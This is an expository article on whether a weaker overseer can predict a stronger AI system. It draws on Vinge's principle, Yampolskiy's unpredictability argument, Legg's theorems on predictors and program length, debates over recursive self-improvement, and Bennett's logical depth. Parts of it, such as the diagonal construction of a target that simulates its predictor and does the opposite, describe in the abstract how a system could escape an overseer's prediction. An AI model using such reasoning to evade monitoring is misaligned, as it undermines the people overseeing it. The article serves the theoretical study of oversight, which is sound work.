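# Program length, logical depth and time limits as measures of when a weaker system can predict a stronger one

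## The claim that a weaker system cannot predict a stronger one

Computer scientists can measure the complexity of a system's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, by the number of steps a program needs to produce it, or by a combination of the two. These measures bear on an older, less formal claim that a less capable mind cannot foresee what a more capable one will do. The claim matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, because people now oversee systems that outperform them at the task they are overseeing. If the claim holds without restriction, nobody can know in advance what such a system will do, but if it holds only for certain kinds of weakness and certain kinds of prediction, it is important to know which. The overseer is the weaker party, a program (or a person following one) with limited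 size, time and information. It tries to predict or check the behaviour of the stronger party, called the target system.

### Vinge's principle

The claim began as a complaint about writing fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a being of amplified intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints a recollection in which the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that nobody, including Vinge, could write it. Vinge (1993) generalized the point in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future" when minds greater than their own entered the plot.

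The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others turned this into a principle about agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The supporting argument concerns Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted move. So whoever writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves, at least "without machine aid".

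The principle applies only in complicated domains. In noughts and crosses, the overseer may already know the best play, in which case no stronger player can exist. The principle is also relative to a domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. An overseer who cannot predict a stronger system's actions may still be able to predict their outcome. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that a passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without being able to guess any of the driver's turns.

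### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even when they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, repeated the argument unchanged.

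The argument assumes that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, and that anyone who makes the same decisions as a system is as intelligent as that system. Even if both assumptions are true, they show only that a less intelligent person will get at least one prediction wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

### Programs, behaviour and predictors

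Testing the premises requires a few concepts from the theory of computation. A program is a finite list of instructions that can always be written as a string of zeros and ones. A universal machine can run any program, given the program as input and enough time and memory. A laptop comes close, as does a clerk with a pencil and an endless supply of paper.

A string x₁, x₂, …, xₙ can also represent the target's behaviour, encoding its chess moves, sentences or motor commands in order. The program and all its inputs, including any random numbers it uses, determine the string.

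A predictor is a program that outputs the target's next item, xᵢ, before the target does. An overseer with access to the code can predict from the target's full program and all its inputs, including secret ones, while an overseer without access can predict only from past behaviour, x₁ to xᵢ₋₁.

### Testing the premises

A reader's comment under Arbital's entry objects that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computation by hand, on paper. In principle they could, because a clerk working with pencil and paper is a universal machine. But if a program examines 100 million positions before it moves, a clerk who needs a minute for each will take about 190 years to reach the same decision.

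If the clerk is as intelligent as the program, then no program is more intelligent than a person who has its code and enough paper, and no program meets Yampolskiy's definition of superintelligence. The clerk can be less intelligent only if intelligence includes speed, in which case making the same decisions slowly does not make anyone as intelligent. The commenter concludes that the principle holds only under time limits, which seems right. The principle then does not apply to an overseer who has a copy of the code and inputs and a second computer as fast as the target's.

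The Deep Blue argument becomes a small theorem once it includes a time limit. Let C be the set of all programs within the overseer's limits on size and time. Suppose the target wins 90% of its games against some fixed opponent, while no program in C wins more than 10% against that opponent. Suppose also that some program in C could name each of the target's moves in time. Adding an instruction to play the named move would produce a program that wins 90% of its games. If the limits allow for the few extra bits and steps this instruction needs, the new program is also in C, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no program in C predicts every move the target makes.

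The same reasoning shows how little this rules out. Suppose a predictor is wrong on a fraction ε of the positions in the target's own games, and each game lasts T moves. A player who copies the predictor plays exactly as the target would until the first wrong prediction. The chance of a wrong prediction during a game is at most Tε, so the copying player wins at least 0.9 − Tε of the time. Since no program in C wins more than 0.1, Tε must be at least 0.8. For games of 40 moves, ε must be at least 0.02. The argument therefore allows for an overseer that correctly predicts 98 of every 100 moves of a system that beats the opponent nine times as often as the overseer can. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on what the mispredicted moves can do.

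The argument does not apply to probabilistic forecasts, because a predictor can know the odds of each move without being able to choose good moves. In an example from LessWrong, an overseer predicting Deep Blue's next move faces 20 legal moves and gives each a 5% chance. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance turn up 5% of the time, but it is useless for playing chess. A second machine, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from the overseer's forecast. On every turn the overseer assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves as to Deep Blue's, yet expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

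RandomBlue also counts against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and target. Because it moves at random, it plays poorly but is very hard to predict.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. If a simpler program could predict the system's behaviour, the system could run that program on itself and know the result early, so they conclude that no such program exists. They grant that an outside observer might foresee whether someone will choose pasta or ratatouille by modelling the person's brain, though this would take more computation than the choice itself. They also grant that people predict themselves quite well when high probability is enough.

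The word "simpler" is the problem, because a short program can run for a very long time. If the predictor is shorter than the target but takes longer to run than the target takes to deliberate, the target cannot run it to learn the prediction before deciding, so the contradiction never arises. The argument needs a faster predictor, but its proponents mostly defend the premise that the predictor must be less complex.

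### What "weaker" can mean

Vinge had already distinguished two kinds of superiority in 1993. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster, which Vinge pictures as a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. "Strong superhumanity" is harder to describe. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

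Overseers require finer distinctions. An overseer may be limited to a shorter program than the target's, so that it cannot contain everything the target contains. It may have less time, or no access to the target's code. It may also have as much space and speed as the target but less stored knowledge, like a chess program without its library of openings. An overseer can have one of these limits without the others. For example, the clerk with Deep Blue's program lacks only time, and a supercomputer monitoring a stranger's encrypted messages may lack only the key.

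Of the reasons a prediction can fail, lack of access is the easiest to mistake for lack of intelligence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a small medical example. An AI system chooses between two treatments to maximise the average of an outcome that blood pressure also affects. The observer has complete statistics on what follows each treatment and assumes that the system has learned them correctly, so the observer can predict the system's choice in that setting. The system then has to choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed value.

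Two causal models of the disease fit the old statistics exactly. For the new patients, one model gives an average outcome of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. The other gives 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The system will choose whichever treatment its own model favours, but the observer cannot tell which model that is. Unlimited computing time would not help, because the data do not show which model the system uses. The system only has to compare two averages, and an observer who could read its model would predict the choice at once.

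Economists have found the same limit between equally capable agents. Foster and Young, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proved that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone.

Bellot and colleagues also loosen the meaning of "predict". An agent is strongly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one. They give an exact condition for weak predictability, which is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the data. Weak predictability may be enough for a safety overseer if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. An overseer might also want to predict every action, most actions, their probabilities, or only the outcome.

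### Candidate measures and four tests

Each of the standard measures of complexity picks out some kind of weakness and leaves others aside.

| Measure | What it counts | The overseer's possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, K (Kolmogorov complexity) | Bits in the shortest program that outputs a string, with no limit on running time | Too small a program |
| Logical depth | Running time needed to produce a string from a nearly shortest description of it | Too little time to unfold a short description |
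| Running time | Steps needed to compute the target's behaviour from its code and inputs | Too little time, despite having the code |
| Time-bounded description length, Kᵗ | Bits in the shortest program that outputs a string within t steps | Too small a program for the time allowed |
| Levin complexity, Kt | Smallest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time, over all programs that output a string | Too little of size and time together |
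| Time-bounded entropy | Uncertainty about data that remains for the best model able to run within a time limit | Too little time to exploit patterns in the data |

A few strings are useful for testing these measures. No predictor, however strong, can guess a million coin tosses it has not seen better than chance. The first million binary digits of π also look random, but anyone can compute them. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. No fast program without the seed can tell that string from coin tosses, but anyone who has the seed can reproduce every bit. The moves of a strong chess program differ from all of these because they serve a goal.

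A measure must meet four conditions to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. A higher value must imply that prediction fails, and a lower value must imply that it succeeds. The result must apply to the specific overseer and target, and someone must be able to establish the value.

The number of states a system can be in is a poor measure of how hard it is to predict. Yampolskiy argues that since a human mind has finitely many states, some minds with far more states must remain beyond full human understanding. But a counter with a thousand binary digits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a child can learn to predict what it will show next. A box that shows a single digit, fixed by a secret coin toss, has only two states, yet no outside observer can guess the digit with better than even odds.

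Many true theorems do not settle whether a particular overseer can predict a particular target. Proving that no single method works on every program does not prove that nobody can predict the program at hand. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators.

Yampolskiy has proposed measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it, which he considers independent of the algorithm's length, running time and memory use. Under this measure, it is almost true by definition that a weaker mind cannot understand an algorithm rated above its level. But Yampolskiy gives no way to compute the rating from the algorithm itself, so an overseer would have to find it by seeing who can understand the algorithm.

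## Program length

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. For an infinite sequence ω, K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that writes ω one item at a time forever. The program's running time and memory use do not affect K. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

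The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Let A and B be two languages. Someone can write, in A, an interpreter for B, which is a program that reads any B program and carries out its instructions. Let c be the interpreter's length. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The constant depends on the two languages but not on x, and swapping the languages gives a similar bound in the other direction. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, the choice of language could matter a great deal for a string of 1,000 bits but hardly matters for a string of a billion bits. Below, c stands for any such constant, and its value may change between inequalities.

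Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The complexity of a million coin tosses is therefore almost certainly about a million bits, because the shortest program that prints them is almost never much shorter than the list of tosses.

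The other test strings are far simpler by this measure. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first million binary digits of π. The output of a pseudorandom generator is at most as complex as the generator and its seed together, however random it looks. The games that a chess program plays against itself are at most as complex as the program, plus a few bits to specify how many moves to print. So the digits of π and the pseudorandom string can have about the same complexity, although a fast overseer without the seed can predict only the digits of π.

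No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a program of m bits could. A search program could then use it to check all strings in order and output the first one with complexity greater than N. The search program needs m + c bits, plus about log₂ N bits to write down N. For large enough N, this total is less than N, which is a contradiction because no program of N bits or fewer can output that string. Compressing a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, since the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs it. An overseer can therefore discover that a target's behaviour has a short description, but has no general method to show that it lacks one.

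### What a short overseer must get wrong

A target with a billion-bit program seems to contain more than a million-bit overseer could hold, and a sound argument supports this intuition. Suppose a predictor p correctly predicts every item of ω, starting with the first. Then we can generate ω without the target by running p on an empty history, recording its prediction as x₁, running p on x₁ to get x₂, and so on. This needs only p and a short loop, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p. A perfect predictor therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of what it predicts.

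The argument extends to predictors that make mistakes. To reproduce the first n bits of the target's behaviour, run the predictor and flip its output wherever it is wrong. This requires a list of the wrong positions. If the predictor is wrong on a fraction ε of the positions, the list takes about nH(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). Ignoring small terms,

K(x₁…xₙ) ≤ K(p) + nH(ε).

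Suppose the target's first million bits have a complexity of 100,000 bits and the overseer's program is 20,000 bits long. The list of errors must supply the other 80,000 bits, so H(ε) must be at least 0.08, and ε must be at least about 0.01. Like the Deep Blue argument, this bound is weak, because it implies at least about 10,000 wrong predictions but still allows the overseer to be right 99% of the time.

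Even this bound applies only to an overseer that lacks the target's code. An overseer that has the code, like the clerk with Deep Blue's program, needs only an interpreter, whose length is fixed however long the code is.

### Long targets that are easy to predict

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg worked out how program length and prediction are related. He defined a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of zeros and ones and outputs a guess at the next bit. It sees only past behaviour, but it has unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody knows when the last mistake has happened.

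By this standard, every sequence that a program can generate has a predictor that is longer than the sequence's shortest program by at most a constant. The predictor counts the items so far, runs that shortest program until it has produced one more, and outputs that item.

A predictor can also be far shorter than its target. Legg's Lemma 3.2 concerns a predictor that always predicts 0. Suppose the target sequence is a million random bits followed by zeros forever. Any program for this sequence must contain nearly a million bits, since stopping it after a million items would give a program for the random string. The predictor is only a few bits long, yet it is wrong about half a million times and never after that. Increasing the number of random bits makes the target arbitrarily complex while the predictor stays the same. A high K therefore does not imply that prediction fails.

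Legg notes that the same holds for patterns subtler than the zeros in this example. Consider a target that repeats one block of a million random bits forever. A short predictor can find the shortest repeating block that fits everything it has seen and predict that it will keep repeating. Once the target has gone through its block twice, the predictor makes no more mistakes, and the same program works for a block of any length. However, the predictor has to store the block, and program length does not count what an overseer stores while watching, so an overseer with a short program may still need a lot of memory.

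### A target that contradicts its predictor

For every predictor p, there is a sequence on which p is wrong at every step and whose complexity exceeds that of p by at most a constant (Legg, Lemma 3.3).

The proof is a diagonal argument. It builds a target system that runs its predictor, p, and then does the opposite of what p predicts. The target runs p on the empty history and outputs the other digit as x₁, then runs p on x₁ and outputs the opposite of that prediction as x₂, and so on. For example, p might predict whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie.

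| Sequence so far | Prediction of p | Target's next item |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The target alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and p never makes a correct prediction. The target's program consists of the shortest program equivalent to p plus a few instructions that run it and flip its output, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

So a target can escape prediction without having a longer program than its overseer, but it must have the overseer's program or an equivalent one and run it, which takes slightly more time than the overseer uses. The lemma does not imply that ordinary targets meet these conditions. A chess program, for example, does not normally contain a program equivalent to the person overseeing it.

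The example also shows that evading a predictor takes little skill. A sequence that one program cannot predict may be trivial for another of the same length. A child would soon predict 1, 0, 1, 0, and so would a predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last digit. Against a predictor that always guesses 0, the diagonal construction produces only ones.

A predictor cannot avoid the lemma's limit by guessing at random. The target can simulate the predictor well enough to estimate how likely it is to predict 1, and then output the digit the predictor is less likely to choose. The predictor's chance of being right is then never much better than one half. Legg credits the statistician Philip Dawid with an earlier result of this kind, that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequence. An overseer can still be perfectly calibrated against a particular target, such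 as Deep Blue.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains the reasoning. Putnam asked for a computable method, meaning one a machine could carry out, that would eventually detect any computable pattern. After seeing enough of a pattern, the method would have to give each next outcome in it a probability above 0.5. But for any computable method, someone can build a pattern by always choosing an outcome to which the method gives a probability of 0.5 or less. This pattern is computable because the method is, but the method never detects it.

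Solomonoff's theory of induction learns every computable sequence by considering all programs that fit the data and giving more weight to shorter ones, but no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg considers whether it would be enough for a program to approximate the method's probabilities ever more closely from below. This is possible for the probabilities of whole strings, but not necessarily for predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's construction rules out a universal method among predictors that can be approximated from below.

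### Predicting every sequence up to a given complexity

Since no predictor can learn every computable sequence, an overseer might instead try to learn all the simple ones. Let Cₙ be the set of sequences of complexity at most n. By Legg's Theorem 4.3, any predictor that learns every sequence in Cₙ must have complexity at least n − c, for some constant c.

To prove this, suppose p learns every sequence in Cₙ. By Lemma 3.3, there is a sequence ω′ that p always gets wrong, with K(ω′) ≤ K(p) + c. Since p fails on ω′, the sequence cannot be in Cₙ, so K(ω′) > n. The two inequalities give K(p) > n − c.

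This bound is almost exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns everything in Cₙ. It runs all programs of length n or less in parallel and predicts from one whose output matches the history. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, and the predictor cannot compute whether a given program will produce another item. It therefore includes a number h, the count of programs that produce output forever. At each step it waits until h programs have produced enough output and ignores the rest. Early on, these h may include programs that later stop producing output, but after finitely many steps only the programs that produce output forever can have produced enough, and the predictor makes no more mistakes.

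Writing down h takes up to n + 1 bits, which make up nearly all of the predictor's length. These bits determine which programs will eventually stop producing output, something no general method can work out. They do not describe any particular target.

Theorem 4.3 concerns an overseer that must predict every sequence in a class, and it guarantees only that a less complex overseer fails on at least one of them. An overseer can still predict some behaviour more complex than itself, as the always-0 predictor shows. Suppose an overseer has a complexity of one million bits and its target two million. By the theorem, the overseer fails on some sequence of complexity two million or less. That sequence may be the one that does the opposite of whatever the overseer predicts, while the actual target may repeat a block of two million bits forever. The two complexities therefore do not determine whether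 this overseer can predict this target.

Nevertheless, there are individual targets that no short overseer can predict. Legg's Theorem 6.1 proves that for every n there is a sequence with a complexity of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The proof constructs a "meta-predictor" that counts the mistakes of every predictor shorter than n bits and always copies the one with the fewest so far. Each term of the target sequence is the opposite of the meta-predictor's prediction, so the predictor being copied is wrong at every step. If some short predictor made only finitely many mistakes, the others would eventually have made more, so it would be copied and make another mistake. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

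This result comes closer to the original intuition than any other about program length. Every short overseer fails on these sequences, however long it computes. The result's practical importance depends on whether any real target behaves like one of them.

### How much time the hard sequences take

Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes a single short predictor that learns to predict every sequence, however complex, whose first n items can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all but finitely many n.

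After seeing n items, the predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards any program whose output disagrees with the history or does not reach item n + 1. It ranks the remaining programs in a fixed order, with shorter programs before longer ones, and uses item n + 1 of the first program's output as its prediction. If some program generates the target sequence fast enough, only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any of these that generates a different sequence will eventually disagree with the history, and any that generates the same sequence predicts correctly when it is used, so from some point on every prediction is correct.

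The predictor no longer needs the number h, because it can use the time limit instead. In each round, it excludes any program that has not produced its next item within 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, even if the program would have done so later.

The length barrier affects only targets that nobody could run for long, because the limit of 2ⁿ steps is so high. A target that spends 10²⁰ steps on every item meets the limit from the 73rd item onwards. A sequence that defeats all short predictors must exceed the limit infinitely often, and by the 200th item 2ⁿ is about 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute", and adds that 2ⁿ could be replaced by a faster-growing function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

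The predictor is also impractical. After 100 items it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, this would take more than 10²⁵ times the age of the universe. A pseudorandom generator that runs forever produces output fast enough for the lemma to apply, so the predictor eventually gets every bit right without being told the seed. But no overseer with a realistic amount of time can tell the same output from coin tosses.

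A guarantee of finitely many mistakes is also weak when a real target produces only a finite amount of behaviour. If the target's shortest program has a trillion bits, the predictor does not try that program until it has seen a trillion items. A longer program can therefore increase the number of observations needed, even where it does not prevent learning.

The analysis changes when the overseer and target have the same resources. Legg remarks that Theorem 4.3 carries over to any measure of complexity under which flipping one bit adds little complexity, including measures that count time or memory. The diagonal argument requires only that running p and flipping its output be about as complex as running p alone. For example, a predictor that spends at most a million steps on each item will fail to learn some sequence that takes slightly more than a million steps per item. The time hierarchy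 theorem, a standard result about what programs can do with more running time, relies on a similar construction. Like Theorem 4.3, the version that counts time concerns a whole class of targets and does not identify which of them the overseer will fail to predict.

Legg considers what a more realistic theory would need. Limiting only the target's time makes prediction trivial, because the predictor of Lemma 6.2 then learns everything. Limiting only the target's memory has the same effect, because a machine with limited memory has finitely many states and must therefore produce its next item in limited time. The theory would therefore have to limit both the target and the predictor, and perhaps also require the predictor to learn quickly. Legg concedes that this is much harder to analyse.

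### Predictors that nobody can prove correct

An overseer might want proof that its predictor works before relying on it. Legg's Theorem 7.1 limits such proofs. If a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, can express the statement "p learns every sequence in Cₙ", then beyond some value of n it proves no true statement of this form, even though infinitely many are true.

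We can show this by writing, for a fixed n, a program that searches all proofs in the system for one that ends with a statement of this form. When it finds one, it outputs the predictor p. The program contains the rules of the system and the number n, which take about c + log₂ n bits, so K(p) is at most roughly that. But by Theorem 4.3, K(p) is at least n − c. For large n both cannot be true, so the search never finds a proof. The argument needs slightly more than consistency, because it assumes that the system does not prove false statements of this form.

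Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000, or a program of 125 characters, for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful prediction algorithms.

That conclusion depends on what "powerful" means. The theorem rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to some complexity, however long the sequence takes to compute. It still allows proofs that a predictor works on a given target, or on all targets that run within a time limit. The proof of Lemma 6.2 does this for a predictor that learns sequences of unlimited complexity, provided they can be computed fast enough.

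### Short programs and great intelligence

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a more intelligent system need not be a longer program, which means that program length does not measure intelligence. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a 500-bit program with enough time and memory could compute the whole history of the universe, including every civilization in it. The Earth alone would have a much higher complexity than the whole universe, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it.

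Evolution provides another example. A program could simulate 10⁴⁴ competing organisms, roughly as many as have ever lived on Earth, and print the winner. However intricate its biology, the winner would be no more complex by this measure than the program. A few million random changes to its genes would greatly increase its complexity and probably make it a worse organism.

*Complexity and Intelligence* takes this further with a 400-bit program that generates a civilization spanning galaxies, whose members have studied mathematics for an unimaginably long time. A human who wrote the program would be far more complex than the civilization, because specifying one particular brain takes many more than 400 bits. The programmer is therefore stronger by program length, but anyone predicting which of the two would solve a hard problem first would choose the civilization.

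Yudkowsky was responding to an argument that a mind cannot improve itself without information from outside. A closed system cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, apart from the bits needed to say how long it has been running. There is also a theorem that any program able to tell whether each program of up to n bits ever stops (the halting problem) must itself have about n bits. Some people infer from this that a mind must gain complexity to solve more problems.

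Yudkowsky calls the inference "formally a non-sequitur". The theorem limits what a program of a given length can do, but it does not guarantee that a longer program can do more. He would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. Taking in random bits also increases a system's complexity without making it better at mathematics. Theorem 4.3 likewise shows that a predictor needs about n bits to learn everything in Cₙ, but most n-bit programs learn hardly anything.

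The argument resurfaced on Twitter, where the user @atroyn (Anton) used it against recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could build a better successor, which would build a better one still. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the reasoning. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argues that a program that predicts more of the world must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity. Anton adds that a program cannot output another program more complex than itself, and concludes that it cannot build a more intelligent successor.

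The last step is nearly right. If a program p outputs a program q without taking in any data, then running p and then q gives the same behaviour as q, so K(q) ≤ K(p) + c. The post accepts this but rejects the claim that better predictors must be more complex. An ideal reasoner that starts from a simple rule and updates correctly on everything it sees has a short description, while describing a poor reasoner's mistakes can take any number of bits. A successor can therefore be both simpler and better.

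One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points along the path and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better.

Another commenter defends Anton by assuming that the original program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must then be at least as long, because a shorter one would contradict the assumption. That step is valid, but a reply points out that hardly any programs satisfy the assumption, and that the first self-improving system people write is unlikely to be one of them. Even for a program that does satisfy it, the successor would have to be longer by more than the constant c before the original could not output it.

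Nobody in the discussion disputes one version of Anton's point. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI system cannot learn how it landed by building a cleverer successor. The missing bit has to come from observation. But most of what a system could gain from self-improvement is not like this. One commenter gives the examples of theorems that follow from axioms the system already has, data it could download but has not examined, and code that could run faster.

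The same commenter compares two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. One has played a single practice game and the other has played 10²⁰. Their source code is identical except for the few characters that specify the number of games, so their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same. Given unlimited time, either version's code could reproduce the other's play if those few characters were changed. But for someone who wants to play Go today, only the version that has played 10²⁰ games would be a strong opponent.

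## Logical depth

Producing the strong version of AlphaZero from its source code takes an enormous amount of computation, which program length does not measure. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this computation called logical depth. A string is deep if every plausible way of producing it takes a long time.

### Bennett's definition

Many programs output any given string. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats them as rival explanations of where the string came from, with the shortest program as the most plausible. A program p is compressible by s bits if K(p) ≤ |p| − s, where |p| is its length. The s surplus bits correspond to "ad-hoc assumptions" in a scientific theory, since a simpler theory would have implied them. The definition of depth is then:

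A string is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

A second version of the definition uses probabilities. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, considers programs typed at random on a keyboard with two keys. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if, among the programs that output it, those that finish within d steps make up less than 1/2ˢ of the total probability. With s = 20, this share is less than one in a million, so an observer can reject the hypothesis that the string arose in fewer than d steps, because it would require too unlikely a coincidence. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, give a short proof that the two versions agree, apart from a constant and the few bits needed to write down s.

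Many later papers define depth more simply, as the least running time of any program that outputs the string and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program.

### Why depth needs a significance level

Defining depth simply as the running time of the shortest program would make it too sensitive to small differences in program length. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 50,000 bits and runs for a million years, while another program for the same string has 50,001 bits and runs for a second. The string would count as deep, although a one-bit difference is very weak evidence that it has a long history. Changing the programming language can also alter program lengths by more than one bit, which could make the second program the shorter one.

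If logical depth ignored program length, every string would be shallow. Any string has a "print program", which contains the string verbatim and copies it to the output in little more time than it takes to write the string down. The significance level sets how much redundancy a fast program can contain before we dismiss it as an explanation.

Whichever s we choose, a small change in it can change the depth sharply. Antunes and his co-authors prove that for some strings of n bits, raising s by one lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of n. For some strings, the shortest program must run for longer than any computable function of n, because otherwise we could compute K by running all programs up to that time limit and taking the length of the shortest one that outputs the string. The print program is fast and has only slightly more than n bits. Raising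 s one bit at a time therefore brings the depth from an enormous value to a small one in about n steps, so at least one step must lower it by an enormous amount. It is better to treat a string's depth as a curve that gives a running time for each level of significance.

### Coin tosses, π and chess endgames

A string of a million coin tosses is shallow. The program that prints it verbatim is fast and almost certainly can't be shortened by more than a few bits, so the string gives no evidence of a longer computation behind it. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a very short program can print it quickly in a loop.

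The digits of π look random, but they have a short description that takes some computation to expand. Bennett considers the second million digits, which a short program can produce by computing two million digits and discarding the first half. He says this string may be deep, although nobody has proved it. A program of a few thousand bits computes these digits on a laptop in minutes, and no program can be compressed by more than its own length. The digits can therefore be deeper than a few minutes' computation only at a significance level below a few thousand bits.

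Chess endgames are a better candidate. Programmers have built tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, about 400 trillion positions. They start from the checkmates and work backwards, marking a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. A program that contains the rules and this procedure could perhaps fit in 50,000 bits.

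The complete table is not very deep for its size, since computing an entry takes only moderately longer than printing it. An extract can be much deeper relative to its length. Suppose we pick a million seven-piece positions by a simple rule and write 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. To output this million-bit string, the 50,000-bit program may have to work through most of the table. A single pass through the table at a billion positions a second takes more than four days. Bennett similarly notes that a microscopic fossil can be evidence of a very long evolution.

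The known faster programs for outputting the extract contain a lot of redundancy. Suppose 14,000 bits of chess rules of thumb give the right answer for 95% of the positions. A program could apply them and then correct the errors from a list of about 286,000 bits. This program totals 300,000 bits and finishes quickly. However, the 50,000-bit program and the rules of thumb together determine the list, so the fast program is compressible by about 236,000 bits. If all other programs that finish within a day are compressible by at least 200,000 bits, the extract is a day deep with 200,000 bits of significance. Nobody has proved that they all are, and there may be a short, fast rule for endgames that no one has found.

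### The slow growth law

Bennett's main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast process that tosses coins can do so only with low probability.

To prove the deterministic part, let f be a process that turns x into y in t steps and has a program of k bits. Suppose y is (d + t)-deep with s bits of significance, and let p be any program that outputs x in fewer than d steps. Running p and then f outputs y in fewer than d + t steps. The combined program has |p| + k bits and, because y is deep, is compressible by at least s bits. Anyone who has the compressed version can recover the combined program and remove f from it, which leaves p. Hence

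K(p) ≤ |p| + k − s + c,

so p is compressible by at least s − k − c bits. Since p could be any fast program for x, the string x was already d-deep with s − k − c bits of significance. The process can add at most t steps of depth and k + c bits of significance. (The exact statement also has to allow for differences in speed between machines.)

If the process tosses coins, the combined program can list the results verbatim. For y to be deep when x is shallow, this program must be highly compressible even though p is not, so the tosses must happen to contain a pattern or match p. The chance of gaining g bits of significance this way is at most about 2⁻ᵍ, or one in a billion for 30 bits, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible.

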